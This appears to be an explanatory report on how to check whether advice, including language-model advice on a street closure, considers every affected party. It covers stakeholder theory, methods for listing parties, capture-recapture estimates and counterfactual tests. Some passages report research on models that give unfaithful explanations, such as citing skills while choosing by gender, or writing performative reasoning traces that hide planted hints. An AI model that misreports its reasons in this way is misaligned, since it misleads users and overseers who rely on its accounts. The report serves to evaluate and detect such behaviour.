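
Geography used to be a workable rule of thumb for deciding who counts as affected. In his chapter of Bowman's collection, Goodin argues that people once had good reason to govern themselves together with their neighbors, because neighbors interacted more often, in more ways and with more certainty than strangers did. He thinks globalization has weakened that reason. Distance is still a fair guide to who is affected by a street closure, though it would be a poor guide to who is affected by advice on where to buy cobalt.

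### The prison owner

Some people gain or lose a great deal from a decision and still seem to have no claim to be heard. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* gives an example from value-sensitive design, a method of building software around people's values. The method defines a stakeholder as anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it. In the example, judges use software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend to help them decide sentences. The judge is a stakeholder because she uses the software. The owner of a for-profit prison is also a stakeholder, because if the software overestimates the risk, courts may send more people to prison and his business would grow. The definition therefore implies that designers should value his perspective, which the paper describes as absurd given the harm that profit has done in prisons.

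Counting the owner as affected is a bigger problem for a universal-benefit check than for a design workshop. If the developer corrects the software so that it no longer overestimates risk, defendants gain and the owner loses revenue. If he is on the list and no one may be made worse off, the correction fails the check.

Some theorists hold that only burdens create a claim to be included. *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* attributes this view to Frederick Whelan and Ben Saunders. The view would exclude the owner when a court first adopts the faulty software, because he only gains from it. It would include him when the developer corrects the software, because the correction burdens him.

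The paper proposes counting people as stakeholders only if the system has a moral or contractual obligation to them. The software owes the prison owner nothing beyond what it owes everyone, such as respect for basic rights, and he isn't a client, so he isn't a stakeholder. The paper also tests the definition on a "divine alien legislator", whom the people of Earth have properly elected but who lives light-years away and can't feel the effects of anything on Earth. A definition based on effects excludes the legislator, but the paper argues that the new definition includes it because the voters chose it to make policy. That argument needs another premise, because the voters may have given the legislator authority, but it doesn't follow that the software has an obligation to it.

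Small changes to the prison example cause trouble for the legitimacy definition too. If the prison company buys the software, the contract makes its owner a stakeholder again. A defendant's young daughter has no contract, so she counts only if the software has a moral obligation to her, which is something a city might want the check to help determine. The paper also aims to exclude people with purely financial interests, which would leave out many of the merchants on the two downtown blocks.

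A checker can avoid some of this by deciding whether to record an effect on someone separately from how much weight to give it, since the word "stakeholder" blurs the two. The record could say, "The prison owner loses revenue, which gets no weight because it came from wrongly long sentences." Leaving him off the list would produce the same verdict, but nobody could see or dispute the judgment behind it. Prison guards who lose their jobs would need their own entry, and probably some weight.

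The same goes for what philosophers call nosy preferences. Arrhenius points out that your choice of reading might upset him enough to reduce his well-being, but that this shouldn't give him any power over it. A resident who never goes downtown but hates the thought of cyclists enjoying themselves there is in a similar position.

*Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* also considers a rule, drawn from critical race theory, that designers should put systematically marginalized people first. In its example, a previously convicted person from a minority racial group takes priority over the prison owner. The rule roughly reverses a ranking by power, but it doesn't help when a plan divides a marginalized group, as the plaza divides disabled people.

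### People who do not exist yet

Future people can't vote, speak at a hearing or appoint someone to speak for them, so Lagerspetz concludes that the all-affected principle doesn't cover them. A parliament may appoint someone to look after their interests, and this may improve its decisions, but he doesn't regard it as participation or as a matter of rights. In Bowman's collection, Arrhenius argues that future people should be represented because present decisions affect their interests. He proposes "guardian angels" who would vote for what is best for them. Lagerspetz's objection has little force against a universal-benefit check, which requires only that people have interests.

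The philosopher Derek Parfit set out a harder problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a few months later, they would have had a different child. A large policy changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two it may have changed who exists.

Suppose a region can either conserve its groundwater or use it up, and using it up would make life there harder in 200 years. The people who would live with the dry wells would never have been born if the region had conserved the water. As long as their lives are worth living, the choice hasn't made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. In the formula for $S(O)$, a person who exists only under one option has no value of $v_p$ under the other, so there is nothing to subtract. In Bowman's collection, Beckman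 and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg note that in democratic theory, the all-affected principle may leave out future people if it covers only those whom a decision harms, even though future people have an interest in avoiding harm.

Philosophers who think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody may leave off the list people who would not have existed without the choice. Others say we can wrong these people by leaving them below a decent standard of living. Parfit thought a future with depleted resources was worse even though it harmed no particular person. He proposed that, if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived.

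A checker can follow Parfit by listing a position instead of a person, such as "whoever lives in this valley in 2226", and comparing how well the occupants do under each option. This stops working when the options lead to different numbers of people. Arrhenius finds that, with guardian angels, some versions of the all-affected principle lead to total utilitarianism, which extends the greatest-total rule to future people. That view ranks 20,000 people with 1 unit of welfare each above 1,000 people with 10 each, because total welfare is 20,000 instead of 10,000, and many people find this hard to accept.

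The problem hardly matters for the plaza, because the city can remove the bollards in a week and most of the people who will use the street over the next few years are already alive.

### Animals and AI systems

Saunders has argued that the all-affected principle seems to give participation rights to beings that can't take part in politics, which he regards as a serious objection. *Vaikutusperiaate ja demokratia* answers that the principle should apply only to those who can act politically, but acknowledges that people once denied women political rights by claiming they lacked this ability.

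Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg distinguish two properties that a member of a democratic public needs. Agency is the capacity to act or judge politically. Patiency, which they tie to sentience or consciousness, is having interests that matter in their own right. A universal-benefit check gives nobody a vote, so only patiency matters for it. If the city cuts down street trees to make room for the plaza, anyone who thinks birds can suffer has reason to list the nesting birds as affected. The trees belong on the list in their own right only for someone who thinks a living thing can have interests without feeling anything. People who reject both views may still list the trees because they shade pedestrians.

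Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg then apply the distinction to AI systems. Governments already regulate how people use these systems, so a decision can affect them in a causal sense. It is harder to say whether they have interests of the right kind. Existing systems pursue goals, but plants do too, in a sense. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg don't want to exclude AI systems merely because humans made them, and they assume that a future system similar to humans in every relevant respect should be included. But they doubt that AI systems will ever have the agency and patiency this would require.

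For now, a checker would probably list the company that owns a delivery robot and the people waiting for their parcels, but not the robot. If some AI systems turned out to be conscious, the list would omit beings that can suffer. But if the checker counted every copy of a program that can't feel anything, an operator could give its side more weight by running more copies.

### Rules a checker can use

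Since no definition settles every case, whoever designs the check has to choose a boundary and state it. The usual tool is a materiality threshold, which leaves out effects too small to matter. In the formula, this means replacing the zero with a minimum difference $m$:

$$\max_{o \in O} v_p(o) - \min_{o \in O} v_p(o) \geq m$$

Theory gives little help in setting the threshold $m$. *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle* (Hayward, 2024) notes that scholars disagree about what makes an effect significant. *Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), a guide for developers, says that the degree of stakeholder engagement should depend on a project's context, potential impacts and scale, which suggests a lower threshold when more is at stake.

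A threshold can hide a large loss that many people share. If $m$ is five minutes a day and the closure delays each of 50,000 drivers by two minutes a day, none of them counts as affected, although together they lose nearly 1,700 hours a day. The checker can add a second threshold for a group's total loss, but then the result depends on how people are grouped. Someone who wanted to exclude the drivers could divide them by neighborhood into groups small enough that each group's loss fell below the second threshold.

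Weights avoid a sharp cut-off between who counts and who doesn't. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses a rule that weights each person's vote in proportion to how much the decision affects her compared with others. A checker could score coverage the same way, so that missing the disabled visitors lowers a response's score more than missing someone who loses a shortcut. To set the weights, though, it needs an estimate of the effect on every party before it starts scoring.

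A declared scope limits the question instead of the people. The city might write, "This check compares full closure, closure from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. and no closure, over five years, for anyone who lives, works or travels within a kilometre." Goodin (2011) similarly argues in *Democratically Binding* that in an ideal world democracies need not limit who votes, but should limit what they vote on. A declared scope makes the check repeatable because two checkers can start from the same options and area.

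The person who writes the scope has a good deal of control over the result. A household 1.2 kilometres away may get most of the diverted traffic, but the scope excludes it before anyone has measured the traffic. Leaving out options can give the writer just as much control. If the city compares only full closure with no closure, nobody will ask who would have gained from letting delivery vans in before 10 a.m. *Vaikutusperiaate ja demokratia* observes that when giving resources to a group isn't even on the agenda, that may be a reason to give the group more power. A checker could apply this idea by letting people from outside the boundary propose additions to the scope.

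The city can also publish the parties it considered and left out, with a reason for each:

- National taxpayers: the grant costs each of them less than a cent.
- Nesting birds: no trees come down.
- People born after 2050: the city can reverse the closure within a week.
- Motorists' group in another city: it objects, but its members don't drive here.

Someone can check each reason, and the birds go back on the list if the contractor decides to fell a tree. The list takes time to write and gives opponents something to criticize, so a city may be tempted to keep it short. It also can't include anyone the city never thought of, so finding them takes a separate search.

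## Listing the affected parties and estimating who is missing

A city can look for the people it has overlooked by working through a checklist of roles, asking each known party to name others, having a language model write a list, or consulting the public. These methods tend to find different people, so it helps to use more than one. Comparing two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many parties are missing from both.

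### Role checklists

A checklist breaks the question "who is affected?" into smaller ones. *A Taxonomy of Stakeholders* (Alexander, 2005) arranges the roles around a new product in concentric circles and points out that few of the people in those roles deal with the product directly. For the plaza, the innermost circle might contain the crew that raises and lowers the bollards. Merchants and pedestrians would come next, and the outermost circle would contain the households on the streets where cars are diverted.

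*AI Sustainability in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, turns the search for affected parties into group exercises for civil servants, with AI in urban planning as the case study. In the stakeholder analysis, a team tries to anticipate how a project would affect individuals and communities, and looks for those who are vulnerable. A separate exercise covers which stakeholders to prioritize. In the "positionality reflection", team members compare their own position with that of the stakeholders. If everyone on the plaza team drives to work and nobody has a disability, this exercise should at least make them doubt that their first list is complete.

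The workbook's discussion of human rights also lists characteristics such as age, religion, disability, language and nationality, which a team could use as prompts. Religion might remind them of a church whose older members park outside on Sundays, and language might remind them of drivers who can't read the new signs.

Checklists for identifying affected parties take little time to use. MITRE's *Stakeholder Identification Canvas*, a worksheet for finding groups that may benefit from a project or bear its burdens, calls for two or more people and at least an hour. The workshop game Judgment Call allows 10 to 15 minutes for naming direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders. *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) kept that timing when it added AI participants to the game.

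The main weakness of a checklist is that it lists kinds of people, and someone still has to find the actual ones. *Stakeholder identification in innovation projects* makes this argument about stakeholder classifications in general, and says they need a separate procedure for identifying real parties. A team that has never visited the street can fill in every row, including "local businesses", without learning that a dialysis clinic above one of the shops sends its patients home by taxi.

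### What official rules require

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act will require some organizations to assess a high-risk AI system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The article covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers. Their assessments must include the categories of people and groups that the system is likely to affect in its specific context. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so the duty applies from December 2, 2027.

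The organization must send its results to a market surveillance authority, but Article 27 doesn't require the authority or anyone else to confirm that the list of groups is complete. A benefits office could submit a list that includes applicants but omits the children who depend on their payments. A city that asks a chatbot about a pedestrian plaza would probably not have to do the assessment, because street design advice isn't one of the Act's listed high-risk uses.

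ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard, covers how to assess an AI system's impact on people and society, including how to document the interested parties. It contains guidance but no requirements, so an organization that misses a group doesn't violate it.

Müller, Hussain and Grundy (2022) note in *So who is impacted anyway* that ISO 29148, an older standard for writing software requirements, calls for identifying all stakeholders with a legitimate interest in a system. The standard doesn't define a legitimate interest or give a method for finding the people who have one.

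Müller and colleagues also interviewed seven software professionals about indirect stakeholders, people whom a system affects although they don't use it. Their example is Robert Williams, whom American police arrested after a facial recognition system wrongly identified him. The interviews suggested that projects often overlook such people, partly because of customers' expectations and tight budgets. Most of the seven knew of no standard or guideline for finding them. Seven people are too few to show how common the problem is, but their answers are consistent with the gap in the standards. A checker therefore needs evidence beyond a completed assessment that its list of affected parties is adequate.

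### Referral

In referral, which researchers call snowball sampling, the checker asks a few known parties who else the plan affects, then asks the people they name the same question, and repeats this until no new names appear. The University of Twente's *Snowball Sampling with Stakeholders* recommends it because people who are already involved are good at spotting who is missing. A shopkeeper on the two blocks might name the firm that collects her used cooking oil at 6 a.m., which a general checklist would probably miss.

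The software researcher Soo Ling Lim tested a referral method called StakeNet on a finished project that replaced access cards at University College London. R-bloggers' *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics* describes her data. Lim used the project's documents and interviews with people involved to reconstruct a "ground truth" list of 85 stakeholders. Her referral list grew from 22 names to 127, in 70 roles, after four rounds and 61 responses. She also gave people a prepared list of 50 names, some of them university staff added as noise, and asked them to pick out the stakeholders and suggest others, which produced 76 names.

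Referral produced 127 names and the reconstructed list had only 85, so validity measured against that list was at most 67%. These totals don't determine coverage, but coverage of roles was incomplete because the reconstructed list included some that nobody on either of the other lists filled. Referral did find an important role whose omission had considerably harmed the project.

The reconstructed list is also a weak standard. R-bloggers notes that hindsight probably influenced the data, since Lim collected it after the project ended. The list would omit anyone whom the documents didn't mention and the interviewees didn't remember, and a name counted as an error may belong to someone the project ignored.

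Lim also asked people to rate the influence of those they named, and used the ratings to rank stakeholders, which is useful to a project manager. A universal-benefit check can use the names but should ignore the ranking, for the same reason that it shouldn't use power to decide who counts as affected.

Referral can't reach a group that nobody in the chain knows. If the city starts with the merchants' association and everyone names other businesses, the answers may stop producing new names before anyone mentions the people who sleep in the shop doorways. *Stakeholder-driven research in the European Climate and Energy Modelling Forum* (2024) warns of a similar bias when a project's own partners supply the first names. It suggests setting selection criteria in advance, or using an open questionnaire to reach a wider group at the start. The city could similarly start one referral chain from each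 row of a checklist.

### Lists written by language models

A language model can write a list in seconds, so the city can ask for many lists. In *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, Ofsa and Topcu (2025) tested how complete such lists are. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 a NASA design challenge for a crewed mission to the dwarf planet Ceres and, in 25 separate conversations, asked it to list the stakeholders. They then compared its answers with their own list of 12.

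| Entries per conversation | Average |
|---|---|
| Correct | 6.76 |
| Too specific | 4.80 |
| Wrong | 0.20 |
| Missing from the answer | 5.24 |

Average coverage was thus 56%. All 25 answers included NASA's administration and mission operations, but only about half included the mission crew. None included the environment the crew and vehicle would have to survive in, although the prompt explicitly allowed environmental factors. Whether an environment belongs on a list of affected parties is debatable, but the model also consistently missed the United States government, which would pay for the mission. Asking 25 times recovers parties the model leaves out at random, but not those it always leaves out. ChatGPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and a current one might well include the government, but it could still have other consistent omissions.

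Researchers have also combined models with referral. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) began with five roles: developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. They had a model take each role in turn and list other stakeholders who are significantly affected by the AI system or have influence over it. They repeated this with the new roles until no more appeared or they reached a set number of rounds. A city that borrows this prompt should leave out the part about influence.

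Zhou and colleagues then had a model play the stakeholders and propose risks, using a companion chatbot as the test case. These risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty on a five-point scale than those from a single model, and were no less plausible or severe. In a second test, 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries worked in 11 teams. Teams that started from the model-generated risks went on to identify more risks than teams that started from risks proposed by 45 AI practitioners. This is good evidence that such lists help people think of risks, but neither test measured what share of the affected parties the method finds.

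A prompt can also fix the length of the list in advance. *The Empty Chair* (2025) gave GPT-4o a transcript of undergraduates discussing sustainability at their university and asked it for three people whose perspectives were missing, so the model's answer can't show how many were actually missing.

How researchers score a list matters as much as how they produce it. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (2026) compared a model's answers, drawn from documents about policy initiatives, with people's survey responses about the same initiatives. On average, the model identified at least one of the respondents' target groups in 95% of initiatives. By this measure, a model that names only pedestrians would succeed against a list of six parties that includes them, even though it covers only 17% of the list.

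*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure. It had language models comment on 558 rules proposed by American federal agencies, which invite public comments on their proposals, and compared the models' claims with those in the real comments. Depending on the model, between 27% and 40% of the human claims also appeared in the model's comments. This rose to between 46% and 60% when the models wrote from the viewpoints of seven kinds of stakeholder, mostly because they then made three to six times as many claims.

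When the models wrote without assigned viewpoints, only 18% to 30% of their claims matched a human one. An unmatched claim may still be right, since it may describe a real effect that nobody wrote in about. The benchmark compares claims, so its figures don't measure how many of the affected parties a model covered. They do show that naming a group is easier than knowing what its members would bring up. Arguments from personal experience made up 5.8% of the human claims but 0.8% of those from GPT-5 mini.

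### Consultation

Consultation can bring in facts that only the people affected know. A driver may point out that a proposed loading bay is on a slope, so a loaded trolley would roll into the road. Spangher and colleagues classed about 30% of the comments in their data as technical, including nearly one in ten of those from individuals. Where agencies had changed a provision, about 11% of the matched comments had contributed wording directly to the new text.

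Usually only some of the people affected by a proposal respond to it. Most of the bodies that Lambeth's council wrote to, for example, never replied. Human commenters addressed 46% of the provisions in the average proposal, while the models addressed 78% to 99%. The provisions that human commenters didn't address may have affected nobody, or the people affected may never have heard of them.

A large number of comments can also come from a small range of people. The Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its 2017 internet rules, many of them copies of letters that campaign groups had circulated. Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments before analyzing them. A city that receives 4,000 copies of a motorists' letter should count them as evidence of strong feeling, but list each affected party the letter mentions only once.

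Consultation takes time from the public as well as from officials. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), researchers listed potentially relevant people and groups, then extended the list through interviews. Sixteen stakeholders took part in the first round and twelve in the second, and the main reason for the drop was lack of time. The people with the most to lose from a street closure may be missing from a consultation because they work two jobs or look after a sick relative.

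Inviting people to a meeting also requires knowing who they are. Müller and colleagues point out that meetings with known stakeholders may not reveal the indirect ones. A notice on the street partly avoids this, because a taxi driver who reads it can respond even if nobody at city hall had thought of taxis. But it won't reach the households half a mile away that will get the traffic. *The Only Way is Ethics* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) advises researchers to identify stakeholders before development starts, so that those people can still object to the project itself.

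The methods that take little effort are therefore worth using first. The city can use a checklist and a model's list to decide where to put up notices and whom to interview, and the people it reaches can then say who is still missing.

### Estimating how many parties are missing

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. This method is called capture-recapture, and a checker can apply it to affected parties by using two lists of them in place of the two catches.

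Let $N$ be the unknown number of affected parties. One list names $a$ of them, the other names $b$, and $m$ parties appear on both. The first list contains a share $a/N$ of all the parties. If being on one list makes a party neither more nor less likely to be on the other, the first list should contain about the same share of the parties on the second:

$$\frac{m}{b} \approx \frac{a}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

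Suppose city staff list 12 parties affected by the street closure, a language model lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. Then $N \approx 12 \times 10 / 8 = 15$. The city knows of $12 + 10 - 8 = 14$ parties, so it has probably missed about one. Subtracting the known parties from the estimate gives a direct formula for the number missing:

$$\text{missing} \approx \frac{(a-m)(b-m)}{m} = \frac{4 \times 2}{8} = 1$$

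The estimate grows when each list contains many parties that the other lacks. Similarly, if two people search the same street and come back with mostly different names, there are probably more names to find.

With numbers this small, the result is sensitive to small changes in the lists. If the staff wrote "disabled visitors" and the model wrote "wheelchair users", someone has to decide whether these are the same party. Treating them as different reduces $m$ from 8 to 7 and raises the estimated number missing from 1 to about 2. False entries also raise the estimate. If the model added tram and ferry passengers in a city with no trams or ferries, the estimated total would rise from 15 to 18. The checker should therefore remove unaffected parties before estimating, and make sure both lists cover the same options and the same area.

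### When two lists share a blind spot

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, and lists from two language models probably aren't. Suppose the closure affects 20 parties, but both models can find only the same 15. They could still produce the lists of 12 and 10 that share 8, and the estimate would again be 15, which is the number of parties the models can find rather than the number affected. The city would believe it had found 14 of 15 parties, or 93%, when it had found 14 of 20, or 70%.

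The estimate can be too low even when neither model has a complete blind spot. Suppose 10 of the 20 parties are obvious, and each model has a 90% chance of naming each one. The other 10 are obscure, and each model has a 10% chance of naming each one. On average, each list then has $9 + 1 = 10$ parties, and the lists share $10 \times 0.9^2 + 10 \times 0.1^2 = 8.2$. The estimate is $10 \times 10 / 8.2$, or about 12, and the city already knows of almost 12, so the search looks nearly finished when about 8 parties are still missing. This happens even if the models choose independently for each party, because both are more likely to miss the same parties.

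In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models and human experts listed the limitations of studies on microbes and cancer. The models tended to give the same limitations as one another, while the experts' answers mostly differed and complemented one another. If lists of affected parties follow the same pattern, a second model would add fewer names than a second person would, and its agreement with the first model would be weaker evidence that the list is complete.

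Comparing a model's list with one that people compiled without seeing it is a better check, because people can find items that models miss. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions, some made by people and some by models, about which records belonged in a literature review. Of the 316 eligible records, seven appeared in only one set, and each of those seven was in a set made by people. The study could not count eligible records that everyone had missed, because researchers could confirm eligibility only for records that had passed at least one of the original screening procedures.

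People have shared blind spots too. City staff and a model may both leave people who sleep in doorways off their lists, since such people seldom appear in planning documents. A third list compiled differently, such as from a homeless shelter's referrals, can show whether the first two overlapped too much, but it still can't show how many people are missing from all three.

Very different lists can make the estimate too high. If a disability charity and a freight association each name six parties and share only one, the formula gives 36, although the city knows of just 11. Each organization looked mainly in its own area, so the small overlap is weak evidence of how many parties are missing. If the lists don't overlap, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

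A high estimate is therefore a good reason to continue searching, at least when both lists cover the whole street. A low estimate is weaker evidence that the list is complete, and neither shows who is missing. One missing party could be the ambulance crews or visitors who lose a shortcut.

### How finely to divide the groups

All of these counts depend on what the checker treats as one party. "Disabled visitors" could be a single entry, or three entries for wheelchair users, blind people and people who can't walk far. The street stays the same, but the estimates change:

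| | First list | Second list | Shared | Known | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lists | 12 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Split one shared group into three | 14 | 12 | 10 | 16 | 16.8 | 0.8 |
| Split one group found only on the first list into three | 14 | 10 | 8 | 16 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Merge four groups found only on the first list into one | 9 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 11.25 | 0.25 |

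Merging four groups cuts the estimated number missing by three quarters, even though no one has found a new party. Coverage also depends on how the parties are grouped. If a response considers 7 of the 14 known parties, its coverage is 50%. Splitting one of those seven into three parties that the response also considers raises coverage to 9 of 16, or 56%. Splitting a party it ignored into three lowers coverage to 7 of 16, or 44%. Someone could therefore get a particular score by choosing which groups to divide.

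Validity is just as sensitive to how answers are scored. Ofsa and Topcu marked an answer as too specific if it named, for example, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which they treated as part of mission operations. ChatGPT's average validity was about 57% if those answers count as errors, and about 98% if they count as real stakeholders described too narrowly.

Software can merge groups automatically, but somebody still has to choose how similar two groups must be to count as one. Zhou and colleagues converted each stakeholder description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merged two descriptions when their numbers were similar enough to reach a set threshold. A lower threshold merges more descriptions, so the final list of stakeholders is shorter. Similarity of meaning is also a poor guide to whether two groups share interests. "Residents with a garage" and "residents without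 a garage" are nearly identical phrases, but only the second group loses its street parking.

A better rule is to split a group when an option would affect its members differently enough to matter to the decision. Residents with and without garages need separate entries if the closure removes street parking. Tourists and office workers on foot can probably share an entry, unless the plan includes something, such as benches, that only one group would use much. The checker should choose this rule in advance and apply it to both lists before matching them.

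Groups will overlap under any rule because, as Leslie and colleagues note in their guide to data justice, people usually belong to more than one community. A merchant who uses a wheelchair belongs under both "merchants" and "disabled people". This doesn't matter when the checker is only counting parties, but adding up the gains and losses of both groups would count her twice. She may also have a concern that neither entry includes, such as whether she can still park close enough to open her own shop.

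## Deciding what counts as consideration and measuring it

A checker has to decide what counts as consideration before it can mark which parties on the reference list the plaza response considered. A response might mention delivery drivers in half a sentence or redesign the whole plan around them. Most cases fit one of four levels, which the table illustrates with sentences from an imagined answer.

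| Level | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Named | Mentions the party | "The closure will affect delivery drivers." |
| 2. Stake stated | Says what the party could gain or lose | "Drivers need to stop at the kerb outside each shop." |
| 3. Effect traced | Follows the plan through to a result for the party | "Drivers will have to park on Mill Street and push loaded trolleys 150 metres." |
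| 4. Recommendation depends on it | Gives advice that would change if the stake changed | "Because of that, let vans in before 10 a.m. and close the blocks for the rest of the day." |

A response usually considers some parties more fully than others, so a coverage score means little unless the checker says which level of consideration it required. Suppose a response names all six parties on a list, states what four of them have at stake, traces the effect on two and changes its advice for one. Its coverage is 100%, 67%, 33% or 17%, depending on the level required.

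A reader can identify the first three levels from the text, although the third also requires some knowledge of the street, because a response can trace an effect wrongly. The fourth level is a claim about what the model would have advised if the facts had been different. The word "because" in the last example doesn't establish that claim, since many pedestrian streets let vans in early in the morning and the model may have copied the usual hours without considering the drivers.

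### Changing a party's stake

The checker can test the fourth level by running the model again with one fact changed. In one version of the question, every shop has a rear entrance for deliveries, and in the other, the street is the only way in. If the model recommends the same all-day closure either way, the drivers' need for access made no difference to its advice.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so one answer to each version isn't enough. For example, the model might recommend an all-day closure in 35 of 50 runs when the shops have rear entrances and in 15 of 50 when they don't. That is a drop of 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 10 runs per version, the standard error would be about 20 points, and the same drop would be much weaker evidence.

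Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used this kind of test to check whether models' explanations of their answers are accurate. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. Then they swapped the candidates' genders but not their ages or skills. The model still chose the woman 70% of the time, although she now had the age and skills first given to the man. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender. They also found misleading explanations from the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including on medical questions.

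They turn the test into a score. Write $P(y)$ for the share of runs that give answer $y$ to the original question and $P'(y)$ for the share after the change. The effect of the change is

$$\sum_y P'(y)\,\ln\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$$

averaged over the alternative values they try. It is 0 if the shares stay the same and about 0.34 in the delivery example. The formula also works when the model can choose among several plans. Matton and colleagues then count how often the explanations cite each fact, and call the explanations faithful to the extent that the facts they cite most are the ones that shift the answers most. A checker could compare the same two numbers for each party on its list. A party that appears in every answer but never affects the advice is getting lip service.

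Some changes in advice come from the wording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) edited 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum without altering the underlying conflict. Trivial edits, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5% of four models' verdicts, which is within the 4% to 13% range for how often the models gave different verdicts on identical text. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. The format of the instructions mattered even more. Verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time between prompts that differed in, for example, whether the verdict or the explanation came first.

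The checker should therefore keep the format and the narrator fixed, and add a placebo version that changes something irrelevant, such as the color of the bollards. If the placebo changes the advice as much as the drivers' stake does, the test has not shown that the AI considered the drivers. The checker should also state the new fact neutrally, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that short additions meant to win sympathy or shift blame moved verdicts in predictable directions.

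If the advice stays the same when a party's stake changes, the model may still have considered that party, because other interests may outweigh the stake. A road closure that delays an ambulance by ten seconds might still be sensible. The checker can raise the delay to ten minutes, and if the model still recommends the same barriers, it probably isn't taking ambulances into account. The test can also miss a party's influence when another party has the same interest. If ambulances and fire engines both need a gap in the barriers, giving the ambulances another route won't change the advice, because the fire engines still need the gap. The checker has to change both stakes together.

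A model may also respond to a person's stake by adding a condition to its plan. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added compromises and other alternatives to 307 dilemmas and found that people and models consistently preferred the compromises. A checker that records only "close" or "don't close" would miss a model's proposal to move the disabled parking bays around the corner after being told that someone needs them.

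The test has a more basic limit when the original question never mentioned the party, because adding "the street is the ambulance station's only exit" draws the model's attention to ambulances. Both versions should therefore mention ambulances and differ only in how much is at stake for them. The test then shows how the model uses a stake it has been told about. The checker has to go back to the original answer to find out whether the model would have thought of ambulances by itself.

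### Reading the answer or the reasoning

Asking the model how much each party mattered takes less work than rerunning it. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) asked models for up to five morally relevant features of a situation, with importance scores that add up to 100. These scores are self-reports, which a checker can compare with the model's behavior. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes one such check. The checker changes the factors identified as decisive in a reasoning trace and sees whether the model behaves as the trace implies.

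This is necessary because traces don't always show the real reasons. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, calls a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer, and advises researchers to test for this before using a trace as evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers planted a hint in the question and models frequently followed it without mentioning it. The review also notes that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to do the task. Traces may therefore be more reliable for hard mathematics, but a model can probably write a plausible recommendation about a street without working through anything first, so its trace may be less faithful.

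*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when the question influences the answer through the trace rather than directly. One of its tests is whether altering the trace alters the answer. In the plaza example, a researcher could delete the passage about ambulances and have the model answer from the rest of the trace. If the new answer still leaves a gap in the barriers, the passage may not have been the reason for the gap.

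A model can write what looks like careful deliberation after it has already decided. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used models' internal states to estimate when each model had settled on an answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the trace. The two often didn't match, most commonly because the model kept reasoning after it had settled. The nine models were fairly small and the questions came from reasoning benchmarks, so the rate could be quite different for civic advice from a large model. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found the opposite failure, in which the reasoning in a trace influences the answer but the model doesn't acknowledge it.

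Traces may still be worth reading. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a finding that internal traces may be more faithful than the text models show to users, and a trace can mention a party that the answer leaves out. Suppose the trace mentions that the fire station uses one of the blocks, but the answer doesn't. A checker that grades the trace would give credit for the fire station, although the city would never learn about it from the answer. It makes more sense to grade the answer for the first three levels, use the changed-stake test for the fourth, and treat a party that appears only in the trace as a possible omission.

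### When a short answer can leave people out

An engineer who asks which bollards suit a six-metre street doesn't need a paragraph on merchants. A response can also reasonably skip a party if every option affects it equally, if its stake is below the materiality threshold, or if the user has already dealt with it, for example by saying that the ambulance service has approved the barriers.

Sometimes a plan protects people without mentioning them. "Close both blocks and keep a four-metre lane clear down the middle" lets ambulances through, but a checker that looks for names would miss this. The changed-stake test might detect it. If the city adds that no emergency vehicles use the street, and the lane then disappears from the advice, the model had probably included the lane for those vehicles. A response can therefore reach the fourth level for a party without reaching the first.

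The silence can still do harm, since a café owner who doesn't know what an empty lane is for may fill it with tables. A workable rule is to require a mention when leaving the party out could lead the reader to make a worse decision or carry out a good one badly. For the lane, adding "so that ambulances can get through" would be enough. Silent influence is worse when the reader would have objected to it, as an employer might if he knew that gender had driven the nursing recommendation.

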